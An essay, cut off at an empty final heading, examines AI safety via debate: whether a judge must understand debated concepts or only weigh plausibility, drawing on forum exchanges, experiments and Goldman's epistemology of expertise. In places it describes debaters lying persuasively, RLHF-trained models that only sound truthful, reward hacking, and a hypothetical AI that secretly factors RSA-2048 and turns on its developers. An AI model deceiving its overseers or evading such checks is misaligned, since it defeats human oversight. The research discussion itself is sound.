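# Can a human judge evaluate concepts they cannot fully understand, and is plausibility enough for a debate verdict?

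## How a debate is judged, and what "understanding" and "plausible" mean

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). OpenAI's short announcement, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the judge to a jury hearing expert witnesses. The judge in the original proposal is a person. Many later experiments use a weaker AI model instead, and some researchers call either kind of judge a verifier.

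Debaters more capable than the judge may use concepts the judge has never encountered. Some researchers think the judge must come to understand those concepts. Others think the judge only needs to find one side more plausible, or to check a single disputed step. These positions are hard to compare because "understand" and "plausible" each have several meanings.

### From question to verdict

In the simplest version of debate, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and training adjusts both debaters to win more often. They are usually copies of the same model, because a much stronger debater might win with lies that its opponent could not refute.

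In the 2018 game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters usually assign one correct and one wrong answer instead, so that they can count how often the judge picks the correct one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 play both debaters, each with three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters wrote each round at the same time because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

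One purpose of a verdict is to provide a training signal, which is how Irving and colleagues wanted to use it. The winner receives a reward, and after enough training the system should give honest answers without a debate. People could not judge every debate that such training needs, so a second model would learn to predict their verdicts and judge most debates. Researchers have since trained models in roughly this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player proposes a solution, another criticises it, the proposer replies, and a judge model rules. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback; reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task properly.) *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise treats the verdict as a label for rewarding a stronger model's answer.

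The other purpose of a debate is to reach a decision. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a person who must accept or reject an answer from a finished model. In their procedure, the person rejects the answer by default if the rounds run out before there is enough evidence. A training game has less room for such a default because it must divide a reward between two debaters, though the judge can call a tie.

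Either use would be unnecessary if people could judge an AI system's output just by looking at it. Irving and colleagues describe tasks of increasing difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as picking up a block. They cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. On harder tasks still, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives several reasons why people's direct answers fail on such tasks: people have biases, they lack specialist knowledge (a malpractice question may need both medicine and law), and some problems, such as designing the best transit system, take more computation than a person can manage.

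Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on human opinion, bases a model's reward on people's ratings of its outputs. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training produces models that merely sound truthful. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues expect this problem to become widespread if AI systems match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. Debate is meant to help by giving a second, equally capable system a reason to point out flaws in the first system's outputs.

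### The argument tree and the central claim

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, answer the question of where the judge should go. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind, she concedes and Bali wins.

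Neither debater mentioned the beaches, the price of the flight, or Alaska's weather at that time of year. The argument tree consists of all the considerations the debaters could raise, the replies to them, and the replies to those replies. The debate followed one path through this tree. The remark about expedited service, at the end of that path, is the final subclaim, a small claim that the judge decides directly.

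One path can count as evidence about the whole tree because Alice was trying to win. She had every reason to choose the objection she expected to damage Bob's case most, so if it failed, the others would probably have failed too, although the judge never finds out whether Bali has the nicer beaches. But if Alice is bad at picking her best objection, her defeat on the passport is weak evidence about the rest of the tree. Irving and colleagues argue, by analogy with complexity theory, that when both sides play well, a short path can decide a debate whose full tree is far too large for anyone to read.

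The judge's certainty is a bad guide to when the exchange should stop. The judge might have felt sure of Bali after the opening answers, then equally sure of Alaska after the passport objection. The exchange should end when the losing debater no longer believes that another statement would help.

All of this depends on the central claim Irving and colleagues make, that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They hope it holds because a lie commits the liar to further claims. In one of their examples, two debaters can see a photograph of a cat and the judge cannot. The honest debater says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The dishonest debater, who has claimed that the animal is a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater can reply that grass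 would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The dispute eventually narrows to one pixel, which the honest debater may reveal to the judge.

If the central claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy. Irving and colleagues hope that training will then settle at a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone, and that both debaters will tell the truth there as convincingly as they can. Where the claim fails, the same training rewards debaters for lying convincingly.

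### Four things a judge might understand

A judge can understand the question, every concept in the supporting argument, the final subclaim, or the rule for awarding the win. The judge may understand any one of these without understanding the others.

A judge who misunderstands the question can reach the wrong verdict, however good the arguments are. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* reports an informal debate about whether two classes of computational problem, PP and BPP, are probably equal. The judge, a layperson who was present throughout, picked the dishonest debater because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected an easy mistake. The experimenters let a judge ask questions during a second debate.

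An example about a mathematical proof shows how a judge could understand a debate's final subclaim without understanding the concepts in it. Alice says that the proof, which is thousands of pages long, contains an error, and she names the place where it first occurs. After some exchanges, she and her opponent, Bob, both accept that the "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique. This final subclaim concerns an inference, so a judge who knows no category theory, the branch of mathematics these terms come from, can still see that the conclusion follows and award the win to Bob. Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy. They asked whether people are in fact good at checking logical statements full of unfamiliar words, and whether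 a debater could hide a flaw in one.

Bob's win also depends on the rule. Alice had committed to the location of the first error, so she could not retreat and dispute an earlier statement. Competitive debaters lose marks for leaving any of their opponents' arguments unanswered, but in this game a debater can win by refuting one point and ignoring the rest. Irving and colleagues foresee a judge who hears an emotionally powerful point and a weaker one, sees the weaker one exposed as misleading, and still believes the powerful one. That judge may have understood every sentence and yet misapplied the rule. Arguments that add up many pieces of weak evidence need an extra provision. Each debater states a confidence level for each point, and the opponent may attack a weak point only if its confidence is too high.

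Under this rule, the verdict can even differ from the judge's own opinion about the topic. If Alice had answered Bob's case for Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should have lost, even though Hawaii might be the best place to go, because Bob had given a sufficient reply to her original answer.

### Three senses of "plausible"

An answer is plausible, in one sense, if it convinces at first sight. Critics of direct human feedback worry about this kind of plausibility because an advanced system may give answers that sound right but are wrong in ways nobody notices. Zhang and colleagues add that a plausible explanation need not be faithful, meaning that it need not describe how the model actually reached its answer. They also say that explanations tuned for plausibility may mislead readers.

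Comparative plausibility is the judge's view, after hearing both sides and their rebuttals, that one answer is more likely to be right than the other. It only ranks the answers, so one can come out ahead even when both cases are weak.

A stated probability adds a size to the order. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges divided 100 per cent between the two answers and received the score

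log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability finally given to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue the debate. Leaving the length penalty aside, an even split scores −1. Ninety per cent on the correct answer scores about −0.15, and ninety per cent on the wrong one about −3.3. Because confident errors cost so much, judges do best on average by reporting what they believe. A judge who thinks an answer 60 per cent likely can expect about −0.97 by writing 60 and about −1.42 by writing 90. The 0–100 scale of Carro and colleagues works differently. Judges there first choose a side and then rate their confidence, with 0 meaning "not at all confident", so a rating of 40 does not mean that the judge thinks the chosen side is probably wrong.

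A bicycle-buying example from a 2018 talk by Askell shows how the senses of "plausible" can give different verdicts. One debater recommends a red road bike, and the other recommends a blue fixed-gear bike that costs $100 less. Suppose the buyer favours the blue bike at first sight because of its price. The red bike's debater then says that the red bike is easier to ride on the local hills, which matters more to this buyer than $100, and the blue bike's debater has no reply. Red now wins on comparative plausibility. But suppose the buyer has also seen no evidence about how either bike climbs and does not know how good the debaters are. The buyer might give red a 60 per cent chance of being the better choice and, having resolved to act only at 90 per cent, buy neither.

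Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, would separate the verdict further from the debaters' performance. A judge may think that debater A argued much better and still answer 50-50, because A has not supplied fully satisfactory evidence. He accepts that many debates will end undecided as long as the decided ones are right. The judge's figure also sets the reward, so 75 per cent for A gives A a small gain and B a small loss, and an even split favours neither.

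Bowman's instruction conflicts somewhat with the scoring formula. A judge who thinks A's answer is 75 per cent likely to be right, but writes 50 because the proof is incomplete, scores about 0.19 points lower on average than by writing 75. That figure of 50 records whether A has met a standard of proof rather than how likely the judge thinks A's answer is.

### Missing facts and missing concepts

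Debaters can have an advantage over a judge through an information gap, where the judge lacks facts that the debaters have, or a concept gap, where the judge lacks the ideas needed to make sense of the facts.

Most early experiments gave the debaters information the judge lacked, because such a gap is easy to create. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that they were replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In their test, two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing six pixels in total to the judge, an image classifier. With six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When the debaters had to commit to their claimed digits in advance, the honest one won on 88.9 per cent of the images. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not falsify them. A judge needs some evidence of this kind to evaluate a debate, and would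 have none in a debate about a coin toss it never saw.

Michael and colleagues hid a science-fiction story from their judges and let the debaters quote from it. The quotes could reveal, on average, up to 1.8 per cent of the text per round. They noted that a debate without a time limit could reveal the entire story, and the judges would then have seen as much of the text as the debaters.

Quotation helps a judge much less with a concept gap. Askell describes a debate about quantum computing in which one side cited a line from Wikipedia that says the sum of probabilities is conserved. The other side's algorithm conserved the sum of amplitudes, and probabilities are the squared magnitudes of amplitudes. A judge can read all of this and still not understand it. The debates in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* used short problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, which require little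 calculation but a careful grasp of physical concepts. Bowman describes a set of graduate-level science questions that trained scientists from other fields mostly got wrong, even after searching the web for half an hour or more. Part of what the scientists lacked was practical know-how, so even these questions do not isolate a concept gap.

Removing the hidden text does not by itself create a gap in concepts between debaters and judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, included tasks in which debaters and judge saw the same material but differed in skill and reasoning. A weak judge may know every concept in an arithmetic problem and still get it wrong. Carro and colleagues gave non-experts questions about unfamiliar technologies with no hidden source. One of them was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing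 market for supersonic aircraft or supported exploratory research. Answering it takes historical knowledge but only ordinary concepts.

### Consultancy

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy to find out whether the second debater contributes anything. In consultancy, a single AI system, or a person playing its part, argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. Michael and colleagues, who introduced the comparison, assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time and doubled its length limits so that judges saw as much argument per round as in a debate. They intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which the expert may be working against the person giving feedback. Kenton and colleagues caution that a consultant who is wrong half the time is probably an easy standard to beat. They also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which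 answer to defend.

Zhang and colleagues observe that, outside the laboratory, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. No one argues for the alternative answer, and any objection has to come from the person's own questions.

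## The view that a judge must understand the concepts in dispute

The most demanding view of the judge's task is that people cannot reliably decide a dispute about concepts they do not understand. Marius Hobbhahn argued for this view in *The limits of AI safety via debate* (2022), a forum post he wrote in about five hours as a course project, and a commenter who writes as bhauth did so two years later, below a post by Google DeepMind's safety team. Rohin Shah, one of that team's leaders, answered both. These forum arguments rest on thought experiments, not data. Hobbhahn withdrew most of his after reading Shah's replies, and only part of either critic's original case still holds.

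### Concepts that are too slow or too hard to explain

Hobbhahn expects debate to work well when the judge and the debaters have a similar understanding of the world and similar intelligence, and to fail more often as these differences grow. One reason is that if a judge cannot verify a concept directly, the debaters have to break it into parts that the judge can verify, which may take too long. In his main example, a person from 1800 has to judge a claim about a video game. In another, the debate is about nature and nurture, and a confident answer might require studies that follow several generations.

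The judge in the second example already knows what heredity and upbringing are but lacks evidence. If the debaters have not seen the relevant studies either, no judge could get the answer out of them. Shah describes the aim of debate as getting the best answer the AI system's knowledge allows, which may not be the true answer.

Hobbhahn's next objection is that some concepts may be beyond a person in principle, however long the debate lasts. He doubts that anyone has "truly understood" string theory or high-dimensional probability distributions well enough to judge a debate about them with confidence. He can also imagine a concept that is obvious to an advanced AI system but that even a clever person could not grasp. In the comments, he asked Shah whether anyone could teach quantum physics to a dog, given unlimited time. Whether the objection holds for people depends partly on whether they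 are above the universality threshold, the supposed level of ability at which a reasoner could eventually grasp any concept.

High-dimensional spaces are a weaker example than they seem, because people can reason correctly about things they cannot picture. In 100 dimensions, only about 0.003 per cent of a ball's volume lies within nine-tenths of its radius. Nobody can visualise this, but a judge who accepts that volume is proportional to the radius raised to the number of dimensions can check it by calculating 0.9 to the power of 100. A verdict may therefore not require "truly understanding" a concept.

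The third objection is that a simple false account may be easier to explain than the true one, in which case a debater who wants to win will pick the false one. This can happen even when the judge is able to understand every concept involved. Hobbhahn's examples include the beliefs that rent control solves a housing crisis and that tariffs benefit the economy of the country that imposes them. Each takes one sentence to state, but understanding why he thinks it is wrong takes some economics and history. Choosing cleverer judges would not remove the problem, because even the cleverest people hold beliefs that seem obvious and will turn out to be wrong.

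Shah replied that the honest debater should call the account a false simplification and name a consequence of it that is wrong. The other debater can then deny that the consequence follows, defend it as true, argue that the full account leads to the same answer anyway, or concede. For example, if a debater claims that tariffs always make a country richer because they protect its factories, the opponent can point out that a country would then gain by taxing the imported parts its own factories need. Most judges could follow that without being taught trade theory.

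Hobbhahn accepted that this would work in a perfect setting, but he pointed to television debates and to well-meaning scientists who kept a wrong belief for years after hearing the correct explanation. He had also warned that judges in a group may hide their confusion to avoid looking ignorant. Shah thought it was an open question whether judges would get such cases right. Hobbhahn came to think the social pressures matter less when the judge is a safety researcher with a strong interest in the answer, but he remained more sceptical than Shah about how rational even the best judges are.

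### When the judge's own theory is wrong

Hobbhahn's hardest case for debate is one he calls "flawed physics", in which accepted physics is fundamentally mistaken and both debaters know it. The honest debater has to persuade the judge that the accepted theory is wrong and then establish a replacement. The dishonest debater can use familiar terms to argue within the theory the judge already believes, and will sound much more plausible. The honest debater wins only if the judge keeps listening long enough to understand the alternative. If the judge stops early, training rewards the deception. An expert judge might do worse than a layperson because the expert has more confidence in the accepted theory.

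Shah conceded that "if you have a short debate then deception is incentivized." He had argued throughout that debate depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, and a short debate about flawed physics may not meet that condition. The concession matters because experimenters usually keep debates short, as Carro and colleagues did.

The discussion also produced a reply that changed Hobbhahn's mind. The honest debater can keep exposing failures and inconsistencies in the accepted theory, and gradually introduce the new physics as a way to resolve them, rather than begin with it. To refute a lie, a debater only has to expose a serious enough flaw in it. At first, the judge only needs to see that the accepted theory's prediction differs from what happens.

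The history of astronomy suggests that this can still be hard. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. Mercury also departed from its predicted path, and Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated where Neptune would be, proposed another unseen planet. No such planet existed, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the discrepancy. In a debate in 1860, one side might have cited Mercury's orbit against Newton, and the other might have replied that there must be another planet. A sensible judge would probably have chosen the second side, because the same reply had recently been right about Uranus. Exposing a failure helps the honest debater only if the judge can tell that the theory is wrong, rather than that a fact is missing.

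Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 proposal, has suggested a more modest goal for such cases. In the online discussion of the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, he imagined AI systems that know a better theory than people can reach, even with the best available help. People may still know the range of energies and distances over which they have tested their own theory. An honest debater could then argue that the question falls outside this range, which should be easier than explaining the better theory. The verdict would be that the accepted theory does not settle the question. Irving acknowledged the drawback that the AI systems would know the better theory and people would be unable to use it. This might be unacceptable in a competition that could only be won with the better theory.

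Wei Dai objected, mainly about philosophical theories, that people can see a theory fail on particular questions without being able to say where it holds. Mercury's orbit poses a similar difficulty for physics. Astronomers had tested Newton's theory most thoroughly on the motion of planets, so a judge in 1860 would have had little reason to think that Mercury's orbit lay outside the theory's range.

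### The box that makes electricity

In August 2024, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan published *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a summary of their team's recent work. One of bhauth's objections to debate, in a comment on the summary, was that people and neural networks often accurately sense that something is unlikely but can't explain why. bhauth argued that a system limited to explicit arguments is therefore weaker than one that can use this sense. Shah strongly agreed that this was a problem and said his team was working on it. Because of this problem, an honest debater might know the right answer but have no good argument to give the judge.

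The other objection concerned claims that something is common or rare, which may take too much work to check directly. Shah found this objection less convincing. He said that to show snow is rare in Africa, he would cite weather records or the continent's position near the equator rather than visit random places at random times to look for snow. In response, bhauth described a judge who lacks the concepts that such an explanation would use.

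Suppose you are debating an inventor whose large box supposedly produces electricity endlessly, and your boss, who is watching, thinks it works. You say that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but your boss does not know what they are or why anyone believes this. The inventor plugs in a device, the box supplies a little electricity, and your boss is very convinced. You then propose sampling machines to see whether any run forever. The inventor points to the sun and the stars, which have given out energy for as long as anyone has observed them. Nobody can wait for them to burn out, and without a shared concept of energy, you and the inventor cannot agree on what these examples show.

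Shah offered several responses, the simplest of which is to argue that the demonstration does not show that the box can produce endless electricity. A hidden battery would have powered the device equally well. Your boss can understand this argument without any concept of energy, but it only makes the inventor's claim doubtful and does not show that the box is impossible.

You could also explain the trick. The debaters are supposed to be copies of one AI system with the same information, so you should know how the inventor is misleading your boss. But both debaters might know from theory that the box cannot work and still not know what is wrong with this particular box. Shah accepted that explaining the trick would fail in that case.

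A third is cross-examination. A copy of the inventor that has not seen the debate would agree that perpetual motion machines are impossible. bhauth objected that this is equally true of the honest debater, which is the same AI system. Shah answered that only the dishonest debater's answers would change with the context. Penalising inconsistency would therefore favour honesty. Your boss could notice that the inventor and the copy disagree without knowing any physics, unless training had taught the copy to repeat the falsehood. bhauth still objected that this gives training two goals, persuasion and consistency, and leaves it unclear how to count inconsistencies when several sub-arguments depend on the same further claim.

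Most of the exchange concerned a fourth proposal, which was to break the claim down until it reaches an experiment your boss can perform. According to bhauth this is impossible. A practical number of experiments can support such a general conclusion only with the help of abstractions such as entropy and potential energy, which your boss lacks. Without them, you would have to examine every type of machine separately. Shah agreed that the abstractions were necessary but denied that your boss had to understand them. He divided the argument into four claims:

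1. Energy cannot be created or destroyed, only converted between forms.
2. Electricity is a form of energy.
3. The box has no infinite source of energy.
4. If the first three claims are true, the box cannot produce electricity endlessly.

The inventor has to dispute at least one of these. The procedure samples one of the disputed claims and the debate continues about that claim alone, so your boss never rules on the others and does not need to understand them. Shah then divided the first claim, which he expected bhauth to consider the hardest, into smaller ones: scientists have tested the principle many times, the results mostly confirm it, there is an overwhelming scientific consensus, there are theoretical reasons to expect it, and together these justify high confidence. The debate would again sample one point of disagreement, and he thought it would reach something fairly concrete quite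 soon. He also warned that it would probably run into obfuscated arguments, which *Debate update* describes as false arguments so large that the debaters cannot find the few flawed steps in them.

Much of this second division relies on testimony. Your boss can find out whether physicists agree about the conservation of energy without knowing what energy is. This answers bhauth's example, in which human experts exist, but it helps less when an AI system has discovered something that no trusted authority accepts. Shah thought a larger debate could probably still work without appeals to authority, but said he did not know the detailed reasons for believing in conservation of energy well enough to work through it.

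At this point bhauth asked what would happen if the judge said "What is energy?" and nobody could explain it. The question applies to the first three of Shah's four claims. The fourth is an inference, so your boss might be able to check its form without knowing the terms, as a judge might with the free functor in Irving and colleagues' example. But to decide whether electricity is a form of energy, your boss has to know something about energy or trust someone who does.

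The commenter also objected that the first claim is not quite correct, citing *E* = *mc*². Physicists can fix the claim by counting mass as a form of energy, but then your boss has another concept to learn. The honest debater is under pressure to simplify too, which is risky if a single refuted statement can lose the debate.

Shah answered that he did not much care whether debate could work when nobody could explain the concepts to the judge. He did not expect so large a gap between debaters and judges, given arbitrary amounts of time and explanation, and he would also keep the gap fairly small by aligning AI systems in stages. In reply, bhauth said that such gaps are already common between people and estimated, without giving evidence, that they appear at differences of about 35 IQ points. Shah responded that human arguments are far more limited in time and explanation than the debates he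 had in mind. Shah's answer concerns what a judge could eventually understand, but real judges have to reach a verdict in hours or days.

It is also uncertain whether developers can keep the gap small. Another commenter proposed adding noise to a strong model's internal activity to produce a series of weaker models separated by small steps in ability. In reply, bhauth doubted this would help, because parts of a model may change abruptly even when its overall ability increases smoothly.

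### The understanding a judge cannot do without

Neither Hobbhahn nor bhauth showed that a judge must understand every concept in the argument tree. Shah's procedure leaves most of the tree unexamined, and the judge can accept some claims on testimony or because the opponent contradicts itself.

The judge must understand the question. Your boss must know that the dispute is about an endless supply of electricity, because running for an afternoon doesn't prove that a box can run forever. The judge must also understand the terms of the final subclaim whenever the verdict depends on their meaning. Competence with ordinary questions doesn't guarantee that understanding. Irving points out in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) that people could be right about nearly all the questions they normally meet and still be wrong about most of the strange ones that trained debaters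 bring them.

The critics' best remaining argument is that a judge needs a third kind of understanding, the ability to tell whether an objection would matter if it were true. Your boss needs it to see that a brief demonstration cannot distinguish an endless supply from a battery, and the judge in 1860 needed it to decide what Mercury's orbit meant for Newton's theory. The debaters can argue about relevance too, but a judge who knows little of the theory may be unable to tell which of them is right before the debate ends.

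## The view that a judge need only find one side more plausible

A judge who cannot follow every concept in a debate may still be able to tell which side has the better case. Hobbhahn took this to be Shah's view when he first revised his post on the limits of debate. Shah's argument was more specific and depended on what happens when an equally capable opponent attacks a claim. Philosophers have asked whether laypeople can make a similar judgment when they must choose between two experts, and legal scholars have asked the same about juries.

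### Fortnite in 1800

Suppose you travel back to 1800 and tell a stranger that you played Fortnite, an online video game, on the day you left. An opponent who knows as much as you do denies it, and the stranger has to pick a winner. Hobbhahn thought you would struggle even to begin, because you would have to convince the stranger that electricity, computers, video games and the internet exist. A person in 1800 could hardly verify any of this, even if they wanted to believe you.

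Shah replied that the stranger would never need to hear the whole explanation. The full argument tree would have to justify all of those claims from things the stranger already knew or could easily check, and it might contain 2¹⁰⁰⁰ nodes. But a debate follows only one path through the tree. If each claim rests on two others, a tree that size is only about 1,000 levels deep, and Shah did not think a path would have to be very long.

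If your opponent denied that electricity exists, the debate might end at the claim that two balloons repel each other slightly after you rub them on your hair. The stranger could test that on the spot, using two silk threads if rubber balloons had not been invented yet. The stranger would see only that your opponent had failed to find a flaw in the claim that electricity exists, and would not learn how electricity powers a computer.

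Chess is Shah's clearest example of how a short path can stand in for a huge tree. Someone who tried to work out perfect play by examining every possible game would not finish before the heat death of the universe. But if that person watches two arbitrarily strong players compete, the players will play perfectly, and the person only has to recognise checkmate.

Hobbhahn still objected that some claims have several necessary conditions. A debater who claims to have played Fortnite has to show both that playing it is possible and that they did play it, while the opponent has to refute only one of these. After losing the argument about electricity, the opponent could say, "Fine, assume all that is true. What about the other condition?"

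Under Shah's rules, an opponent who says this loses immediately, just as Alice would have lost the holiday debate by switching to Hawaii. Your opponent gets one attempt to show a problem and should use it on the weakest part of your case. Shah accepted that the judge could not then explain why the second condition holds. But your opponent's choice to attack the first condition suggests the judge would have found the second more trustworthy.

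The example has a weakness that neither of them discussed. A good opponent would concede that electricity exists, because you could demonstrate it. They would also grant you the computers and the internet, and claim only that you spent the day packing. The stranger would then have to decide what you did on one day in 2022, and no experiment in 1800 could settle that. Shah's reply shows how the stranger could get past the unfamiliar concepts, but the best attack relies on the stranger's lack of information about your day, which is a separate problem.

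### What a failed attack shows

In his first revision, Hobbhahn wrote that the judge only needs to find the concepts "sufficiently plausible" and does not need to understand every one fully. The stranger in 1800 would only need to believe your claim about electricity more than the counterclaim. Hobbhahn also understood Shah to mean that a debate is ultimately about the plausibility of the original statement, however many parts it has.

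Shah said that this last point was not what he meant. In his restatement, you can have a justified belief in a claim if one expert endorses it and a second, equally capable expert, who cares only about defeating the first, cannot show a problem with it. Hobbhahn then revised his post again to correct his account of how the opponent chooses what to attack, but he kept the words "sufficiently plausible".

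These two standards can give different results. In 1800, many natural philosophers thought of electricity as a weightless fluid, and a stranger who had read their books would probably have found this plausible. That might be enough under Hobbhahn's wording, but under Shah's the claim would also have to hold up against an opponent who knows about electrons and wants to win.

How much a failed attack should raise the judge's confidence depends on how often attacks succeed against false claims and how often they succeed against true ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the disputed claims are true. The opponent finds the flaw in 90 per cent of the false claims, and the judge recognises 90 per cent of those flaws, so 81 per cent of the false claims are defeated and 19 per cent survive. The judge also wrongly accepts an objection to 10 per cent of the true claims, so 90 per cent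 of those survive. A claim that survives is then about 83 per cent likely to be true.

If the judge recognises only half of the flaws that the opponent finds, a surviving claim is 62 per cent likely to be true. If the judge also accepts bad objections to 45 per cent of the true claims, true and false claims survive equally often, so the judge learns nothing from a claim's survival.

Shah's argument therefore assumes that the opponent can find a flaw if there is one. Equal ability does not guarantee this. Shah's own example is an AI system that looks for the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored, and turns against its developers if it finds them. An equally capable opponent cannot find the factors either, so it cannot expose the deception until the system has acted. Shah thought that giving the debaters access to each other's internal workings could solve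 this in theory. Obfuscated arguments are another case where equal ability is not enough. Using copies of the same model is also risky, because neither copy will attack a false belief that both hold.

The argument also assumes that the opponent wants to find the flaw. A zero-sum game gives the opponent an incentive to attack, but it rewards persuading the judge. If the stranger in 1800 is certain that no message can cross an ocean in a second, your opponent may do best by attacking your account of the internet, even though it is true. The claims your opponent leaves alone are the ones this stranger would have accepted, and they are likely to be true only if the stranger is good at judging such claims after hearing both sides.

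80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, drew a similar distinction in its introduction to a podcast interview with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal. It reasoned that if one AI system is free to attack another's ideas in any way it likes and always fails, then probably every line of attack would have failed. It left open whether the ideas were right, because nobody knew whether honesty was the best strategy in debate.

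Under Shah's standard, the judge doesn't need to understand the points nobody attacked, but does have to recognise a successful attack. A judge like the boss in bhauth's perpetual motion example could hear a good objection and still side with the inventor.

### A novice and two experts

People were choosing between experts they could not check long before anyone proposed using AI debaters. The philosopher John Hardwig described a layperson's trust in an expert as necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice could have good reasons to trust one expert over another. He assumed that the novice lacked the time, money or ability to learn the subject before deciding. A debate judge is usually in the same position.

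Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and the novice cannot tell from their own knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice may be able to check it. A statement can be esoteric because the novice does not understand its vocabulary, or because the novice understands it but cannot assess it. These two cases roughly correspond to a concept gap and an information gap. Even a novice who accepts an expert's evidence may be unable to tell how strongly it supports the conclusion.

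A novice in this position can rarely be justified in believing a conclusion directly, by accepting the premises and seeing that the conclusion follows. Goldman thinks indirect justification may still be possible. Suppose the first expert offers an apparent rebuttal whenever the second presents evidence, while the second never manages to rebut the first. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but the pattern may indicate that the first expert knows more about the question and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman calls this pattern "dialectical superiority" and does not regard it as conclusive.

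One objection is that skill in argument is a weak sign of truth, and Goldman accepts much of it. An expert who answers quickly and smoothly may have thought about the objections before, or may just be a practised debater or a well-coached witness. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that a confident manner is an especially poor guide where people can make money from it, as in adversarial legal systems. The novice also has to tell a real rebuttal from a reply that only sounds like one. An expert with no good answer can usually give such a reply, and a novice who simply counts replies will give credit for it.

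Goldman's novice infers from an expert's performance that the expert knows more, and is therefore probably right. The judge of a debate between two copies of one AI system cannot infer that the winner knows more, because copies with the same information know equally much. The winner may have performed better because it had the easier side to defend. Irving and colleagues hope that the true answer is easier to defend because lies are hard to maintain, but an answer can also be easier to defend because it is simple or agrees with what the judge already believes.

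Goldman lists four other sources of evidence:

- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the two experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials
- evidence about the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' past record of being right

These sources are less useful when the experts are two copies of one model.

Agreement is worth less than it appears if the experts depend on one another. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis *H*, and the novice learns that expert Y believes it too. On Goldman's analysis, Y's agreement adds evidence only if

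P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is true) > P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is false).

If a follower repeats whatever a guru believes, both probabilities are 1, so the follower's opinion adds no evidence, even if the guru is very reliable. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 80 per cent of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether or not *H* is true. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. A judge who polls further copies of the debaters' model should still be cautious, because copies with the same information tend to make the same mistakes.

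A novice can often find out about experts' interests more easily than about their technical competence. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can use a difference like this to decide whom to trust. In a debate, however, both sides have the same interest in winning. *Living with Ignorance* (Guerrero, 2016) uses the term "strategic expertise" for situations in which all the experts may be biased or have interests that differ from the novice's, and the judge of a debate is always in such a situation.

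Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a statement that a novice cannot check now can become checkable later. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who watches someone make many such predictions correctly can conclude that this person has special knowledge, without acquiring that knowledge. The novice can conclude the same about a mechanic whose repairs keep working.

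Two copies of a model share one track record, so the judge cannot use it to choose between them. But researchers can measure the track record of the debate procedure by holding debates about questions whose answers they know, or will know later, and counting how often the judge picks the right side. A good record would give a judge some reason to trust verdicts on similar questions. That reason weakens as questions become less like the ones researchers can check, and debate is supposed to be most useful for questions they cannot check.

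### Comparing explanations in court

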